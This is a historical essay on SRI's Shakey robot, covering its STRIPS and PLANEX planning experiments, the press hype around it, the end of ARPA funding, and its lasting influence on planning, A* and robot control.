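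In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) described a version of PLANEX that could already leave out unnecessary steps and repeat others. With macro operators, PLANEX could also repeat a step with a different door or room. Making a new plan after every action would have given still more freedom, but Fikes and colleagues rejected this because it required too much computation. A four-step plan took three minutes to produce.

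PLANEX relied on the world model for its checks, so it could respond to a failure only after Shakey's action routines and sensors had recorded it there. The Markov tables inside the individual actions handled many small errors before they reached PLANEX.

### Commands in English

The team typed Shakey's tasks on a teletype. Coles's translation program, called ENGROB in the second system, recognised a small range of English sentence patterns and used rules to translate each into a logical statement. It could handle commands to go somewhere, push objects together, or block or unblock a door.

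This was a convenient way to state a goal, but far from ordinary conversation. One command in the second system was "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK", so the person typing had to use the codes for rooms and doors in Shakey's model. Spoken commands were not yet possible. In February 1972 Raphael said SRI's project on understanding speech had just begun.

STRIPS also required every task to describe a desired state of the world. Raphael's example of a command that did not fit was to go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway. This command describes a procedure that needs a loop, but STRIPS produced only fixed sequences of actions.

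### Two tasks with one plan

*Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, the project's report for the year to October 1971 by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the second system at work. It describes two experiments that the team was still planning and the results the team expected. Nilsson confirms that the team later carried out the experiments and filmed them.

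The experiments used seven rooms and eight doors, and the model began with 170 statements. In the model, the contents of every room were known except those of the "mystery room". Shakey started in a room next to it.

The first task is the command quoted above. Shakey has to reach the room with a clock on the wall and use BOX2 to block the door between that room and the one housing the PDP-10. STRIPS produces a general plan with five steps:

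1. Go to a door.
2. Go through it into a second room.
3. Go to another door.
4. Go through it into a third room.
5. Block a door there with a box.

PLANEX first uses this plan to send Shakey through the mystery room. Once Shakey is inside, the experimenters place a box in front of the door to the clock room. The vision routines find the box, name it BOX3 and add it to the model, along with the fact that it blocks the door. The driving routine cannot continue, so control returns to PLANEX.

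PLANEX finds that the same general plan still works with different rooms and doors. The mystery room now serves as the starting room and the PDP-10 room as the second room. Shakey goes through the PDP-10 room into the clock room, entering by the door it has to block. It then pushes BOX2 around BOX1 and leaves BOX2 in front of that door.

Two features of the experiment made this recovery easier. The new box was in the only room where the programs allowed for unknown objects and used the camera to look for them. The detour also went through two doors, like the original route. If the only detour had gone through three doors, the plan would not have fitted and STRIPS would have had to make a new one.

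Hart and Nilsson produced the film *Shakey: An Experiment in Robot Planning and Learning*, which appeared in 1972. Fikes and colleagues describe a sequence from it that matches the planned recovery. The robot enters a second room, finds a box blocking the door to the third, and reaches that room through a fourth. They do not describe the second task or report how often such recoveries succeeded, so their account is good evidence that the detour worked, but not that such recoveries were reliable.

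For the second task, Shakey must clear the door that BOX3 is blocking. STRIPS selects the operator for unblocking a door, which requires Shakey to be in the mystery room. Shakey is still in the clock room, and both the direct door and the route through the PDP-10 room are now blocked. However, the first four steps of the saved plan take the robot from any room through a second and into a third. STRIPS reuses these steps and adds the unblocking action. PLANEX then fills in the remaining route, through the room with a ramp to the hallway. STRIPS also saves this new plan, which contains part of the old one as a single step.

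The team used "learning" to mean that STRIPS stored a solution in a form it could apply to other rooms and objects, which made later planning faster. It saved the plan before the robot carried it out, so the learning came from solving the problem and not from the robot's movements.

If an action repeatedly failed to produce an effect on its add list, STRIPS would go on planning as though it worked. Fikes and colleagues suggested removing the effect from the operator, tightening the precondition, or changing the action itself, but they had no method for making these changes automatically. They also warned that a growing collection of plans could eventually overwhelm the system. STRIPS deleted an old plan if a newer one contained it entirely, but the team had not tried deleting plans for being seldom used.

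## Why Shakey is called the first, and why ARPA stopped paying

Shakey is called a first because of its planning, though institutions word the claim differently. The Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, which exhibits the robot, calls it "the first mobile robot to reason about its actions". SRI calls it the first that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. DARPA claims in an online timeline of its achievements that Shakey was the first mobile robot with enough artificial intelligence to find its own way through a set of rooms. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, uses the boldest wording. Its plaque begins by calling Shakey "the world's first mobile, intelligent robot", according to IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*.

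The museum's version of the claim is the easiest to test. In this sense, a robot reasons about an action if it works out what the action would change, compares it with the alternatives and chooses before moving. STRIPS did this by trying out moves and pushes in hypothetical copies of the world model. This does not require self-awareness. The model included statements about the robot, but they were the same kind as its statements about a box.

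### Earlier and rival machines

SRI's proposal of December 1965, which *1967* reproduces, named three modern forerunners: Grey Walter's "turtles", Claude Shannon's maze-running rat and the Johns Hopkins Beast. Walter built his machines, usually called tortoises, in the late 1940s. Simple circuits linked a light sensor and a touch switch to the motors, so a tortoise steered towards a light and backed off when it hit something. Shannon's rat found its way through a maze by trial and error and could then repeat the route. The Beast was more elaborate, with sonar, photocells and an arm that felt for wall sockets, but its electronics also linked sensing directly to action. None of the three chose an action by predicting the results of several possible ones.

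The Stanford Cart is a closer rival. Carnegie Mellon University's *SRI's Shakey*, a web page by the roboticist Hans Moravec, lists the two together as the first mobile robots under computer control, so Shakey shares that claim. Both carried television cameras and had radio links to room-sized computers. But around 1970 the cart was following a white line on the ground, and it was 1979 before Moravec's programs got it across a room full of chairs by planning a path between them. The museum's claim for Shakey therefore still holds, and it was already true of the first system in 1969, which used proofs to plan.

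The broader claims that Shakey was first are harder to defend. People don't agree on a threshold for "intelligent", and the plaque's statement that Shakey could "communicate using ordinary English" is generous, since the program needed the code DPDPCLK for a door. In Kuipers and colleagues, Hart also calls Shakey the first system to integrate AI software with physical hardware. That is doubtful unless the hardware has to be mobile, because Heinrich Ernst had connected a computer to a mechanical hand at MIT by 1962, and by 1968 a computer at Stanford was using a camera and an arm to sort coloured blocks.

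### How well it worked

Moravec writes in *Robot* (1998) that "on a very good day" Shakey could, over a period of hours, make and carry out a plan to move around and push blocks. He describes its vision as weak, and on the Carnegie Mellon page he adds that it located large blocks "alas unreliably". SRI's own reports support him. According to them, the region-finding routines frequently merged areas that should have stayed separate, such as two walls meeting at a corner, and failed to join fragments of a single surface.

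Robots of the period often took hours to complete a task. Freddy II, a robot arm with two cameras at the University of Edinburgh, took about four hours to assemble a toy car and a toy boat from a mixed heap of parts. Its slow computers accounted for most of that time.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who took part in the 2015 retrospective, guessed that Shakey probably never travelled a kilometre in its working life. Over the four years from 1969 to 1972, a kilometre is about 70 centimetres a day. He compared this with three robots at Carnegie Mellon that had together covered 1,000 kilometres by November 2014. Distance is a poor test of a robot that often had to stand still while a computer finished making a plan or processing a picture, but it does show how little practice the programs had in the real world.

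Hart recalled that Shakey would sometimes stop in the middle of a task and spin repeatedly. The team eventually traced this to a cable-unwinding routine left over from when a cable connected the robot to the ceiling.

A more basic limit was that Shakey's surroundings hardly ever changed on their own. One SRI report described the usual setting for robot research as "a dull sort of place" where even time stood still until the robot moved, and added that the robot could not take on a second problem until it had finished the first. Shakey's slowness mattered little under these conditions, but in a busy corridor a plan that took minutes to compute could have been out of date before the robot started.

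### The "first electronic person"

Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, gave readers a very different impression. It is the article people still quote, although the *New York Times* had covered Shakey and the robots at MIT and Stanford in April 1968.

Darrach describes a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at every open door, and finds the platform in the fourth room. It pushes a ramp into place, detects that only one corner is touching, nudges the ramp until the gap closes, then drives up and pushes the block off.

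The ramp task was real, but the rest of the scene is hard to reconcile with the technical record. The first system worked in one laboratory room, and the team did not complete the second until 1971. To travel at four miles an hour, the vehicle would have needed more than 2,200 motor steps a second, and SRI itself described it as slow. STRIPS could not have planned a tour of every open doorway, although a programmer could have written a special routine for it. Darrach's figure for the computer's capacity, more than 7 million bits, does match the new PDP-10, whose 192K words of 36 bits come to almost 7.1 million.

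His claims about what Shakey could do next were less careful. He wrote that with the right devices and instructions, it could spend months on the moon gathering rocks and laying planks across crevices. He also wrote that with very little change it could work in warehouses and libraries and on assembly lines. Shakey had no arms and needed a nearly flat floor.

In the article's most famous passage, Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Darrach reports that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and often asked for 15 years instead. No such machine existed by 1978 or 1985, when the two forecasts expired.

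Minsky denied making the remark and was still denying it in 1997. He accused Darrach of inventing many of the quotations, but *Life* would not print a retraction. It did print a letter from Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, who regretted the article's "Frankenstein atmosphere" and explained that the purpose of the research was not simply to build robots but to develop computer models for testing psychological theories. Since it is Darrach's word against Minsky's, the quotation is weak evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970.

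Decades later, Hart said that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". He also remembers attacks from skeptics, especially the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that artificial intelligence was impossible in principle. Rosen called such critics "naysayers" and thought the best response was to carry on. Union representatives worried about jobs also visited, and Hart said in 2017 that they had been the most accurate in the long run.

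### "No more robots"

At the IEEE ceremony that year, Nilsson recalled that the first contract was worth about $300,000 over roughly 18 months. ARPA renewed its support through 1971. Then, in his words, the agency said "no more robots", and the project ended in 1972.

Meanwhile, SRI had been working on a way to avoid the long searches that STRIPS needed. Earl Sacerdoti, a Stanford graduate student at SRI, wrote a planner called ABSTRIPS, which first made a rough plan using only the most important preconditions and then added the others in stages. His later program, NOAH, had operators at several levels of detail and could leave two steps unordered until the details of the plan gave a reason to order them. SRI hoped to use NOAH in a successor to Shakey, but ARPA would not pay for another robot.

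The group continued its research without a robot by having a person take the robot's place. The computer would work out a plan and give the person instructions. This idea became the Computer-Based Consultant, which was meant to guide an inexperienced mechanic through work on equipment such as an air compressor. The project kept the planning and vision research going until 1975. Nilsson said it ended because "DARPA saw through that".

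SRI still wanted to build hardware. In a proposal written after June 1973, it outlined a two-year programme to build new research equipment, with a vehicle and an arm in the first year and a vision system in the second. That summer, after a period of inactivity, Shakey gave its last public demonstration and was then retired. Rosen moved on to industrial robots, with funding from other sponsors.

### Explanations for the end

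When Nilsson told the story in 2017, Hart interrupted to attribute ARPA's decision to stop funding Shakey to the Mansfield Amendment, which required Defense Department research to be directly relevant to military needs. *The Cold War Blank Check*, an anonymous online history from KubeDojo, dates the law to 19 November 1969. If the amendment was the cause, its effect was delayed, because ARPA kept funding Shakey for about two more years.

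Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, attributes the delay to the agency's managers, who softened the law's effect until about the mid-1970s by stressing applications when they described computer research. He quotes Larry Roberts, who then directed the Information Processing Techniques Office, as saying that the amendment had created "a particular problem" for him. Shakey was years away from any practical use, although a reconnaissance robot should have been easy to present as military research, and one visiting general asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on it. The Computer-Based Consultant looked closer to practical use.

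Feigenbaum attributes the change to ARPA's interests shifting from robotics to speech understanding and knowledge-based systems, which are programs that rely on a large store of facts about a subject. He was a leader in knowledge-based systems, so his own field gained from the change. The timing is consistent with his account of speech, which KubeDojo lists as a separate category in the office's programme for the 1971 fiscal year. SRI went on to work in both fields.

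ARPA's side is harder to find. DARPA's timeline does not mention the end of the project, and it places the robot's debut six years after the funding began, although Shakey was pushing boxes by 1969. The closest to an inside account is *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), by Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who worked on the same office's programmes in the 2000s. They write that the agency realised how hard it was to combine all the parts of intelligence in one system, so it backed away and funded work on vision, speech, planning and other problems separately. Their explanation is technical, whereas Hart's is political. However, they were looking back half a century and had not made the decision themselves.

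The demand for applications is the most convincing explanation for ARPA's decision to stop funding Shakey. Dreyfus went further and blamed the project's own flaws, but ARPA kept paying for SRI's planning and vision methods in the Computer-Based Consultant, where a mechanic replaced the robot. It would have had little reason to do so if it had concluded that those methods were failures. It seems the agency could no longer justify the robot. Feigenbaum's account helps to show where the money went. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) similarly concludes that the funder's changed expectations exposed SRI's programme to criticism despite its real achievements.

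Researchers in Britain also faced pressure. Edinburgh suspended its work on Freddy in the mid-1970s, partly because of an unfavourable assessment commissioned by the Science Research Council.

ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, later returned to mobile robots. Its Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s did not succeed. In 2004 it held a race for driverless cars across more than 130 miles of desert trails, and no vehicle lasted 30 minutes. Five vehicles finished the race it held a year later.

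### What lasted

A* has spread furthest from its origins. Nilsson, in Kuipers and colleagues, writes that most route-finding programs for maps use some variant of it, and he quotes a games consultant who called it by far the most used method for moving characters. The Mars rover Curiosity uses Field D*, a descendant that can revise a route when the rover discovers new obstacles. Linguists have used A* to speed up the analysis of sentences. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017) reports that by 2015 nearly 5,000 publications had cited the A* paper and 460 US patents had referred to the method, though citations measure attention more than use.

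Faster planners replaced STRIPS, but many of them kept its way of describing an action by its preconditions, add list and delete list. PDDL, a language introduced in 1998 for planning competitions, also defines actions by their preconditions and effects. Other planners combine STRIPS-style descriptions with NOAH's idea of filling in a rough plan step by step. One of these, SIPE-2, planned production at an Australian brewery. Some video games plan their characters' actions in a similar way.

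Duda and Hart's version of the Hough transform is used in cars to detect lane markings, which helps warn drivers when they drift.

The influence of Shakey's layered control is harder to establish. Nilsson names later robots with layered programs, including the Deep Space 1 spacecraft and an underwater vehicle in Monterey Bay. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won the 2005 desert race with a car called Stanley, wrote that "at the core we had layers just like Shakey". This resemblance does not prove that the later designs derived from Shakey's. Programmers had arranged software in layers before Shakey, as Nilsson acknowledges, and engineers could have come up with the same division independently.

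### Brooks's objection

From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that robots should not work the way Shakey did. A robot that senses, updates a model, plans and then acts is slow, and its actions are only as good as the model. Brooks thought Shakey had managed because its builders had made its rooms so simple. He proposed connecting sensors to motors through many simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, all running at once. Higher behaviours could override lower ones, but no central program kept a description of the world. Brooks argued that the world was its own best model, so the robot could look again whenever it needed to know something.

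The objection is partly right, because PLANEX depended on the world model and the vision routines depended on specially prepared rooms. But Shakey's touch reflexes and Markov tables made it less rigid than the criticism suggests. In the 1990s Nilsson developed the tables into what he called teleo-reactive programs. These check their conditions continuously, even during an action, and drop the action as soon as a different condition takes priority. Dozens of papers and many robots have used them.

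Looking again also has limits, because a robot in one room cannot see a box two rooms away. To fetch the box, it needs some record of where the box is and which doors lead there. Feigenbaum says a Japanese company showed him a large humanoid robot in 1993 that could walk and climb stairs but had no goals and solved no problems. Nilsson made the same complaint in 2017 about robots that move well but "don't know what they're doing". Robots that combine quick reactions with a planner meet both sides' objections, but their software is more complicated.

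Brooks sat on a panel that discussed Shakey at a robotics conference in 2015. Robohub reports that the panel's consensus was that the robot's biggest contribution was the whole system rather than any one method. Nilsson's team at SRI had written Shakey's hierarchy of actions by hand, but that same year he suggested that robots might learn theirs the way deep, many-layered neural networks learn to recognise images and speech.

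### Into the museum

Most of the team met on 18 August 1983 to say goodbye to Shakey before it went to The Computer Museum in Boston. It later moved to the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, a few miles from where SRI had built it. When that museum opened its permanent exhibition in January 2011, it made Shakey the main exhibit for artificial intelligence and robotics, though it described the robot as "not a practical tool".

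Carnegie Mellon's Robot Hall of Fame admitted Shakey in 2004. Two years later *Wired* magazine ranked it fifth among the 50 best robots ever, behind Stanley, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and two fictional robots.

Shakey received an IEEE Milestone in February 2017, the 174th in a programme for engineering achievements at least 25 years old and the first for a robot. At the ceremony, a hotel delivery robot called Relay, which navigates with A*, brought in the evening's agenda while Shakey stayed in its glass case on the exhibition floor.
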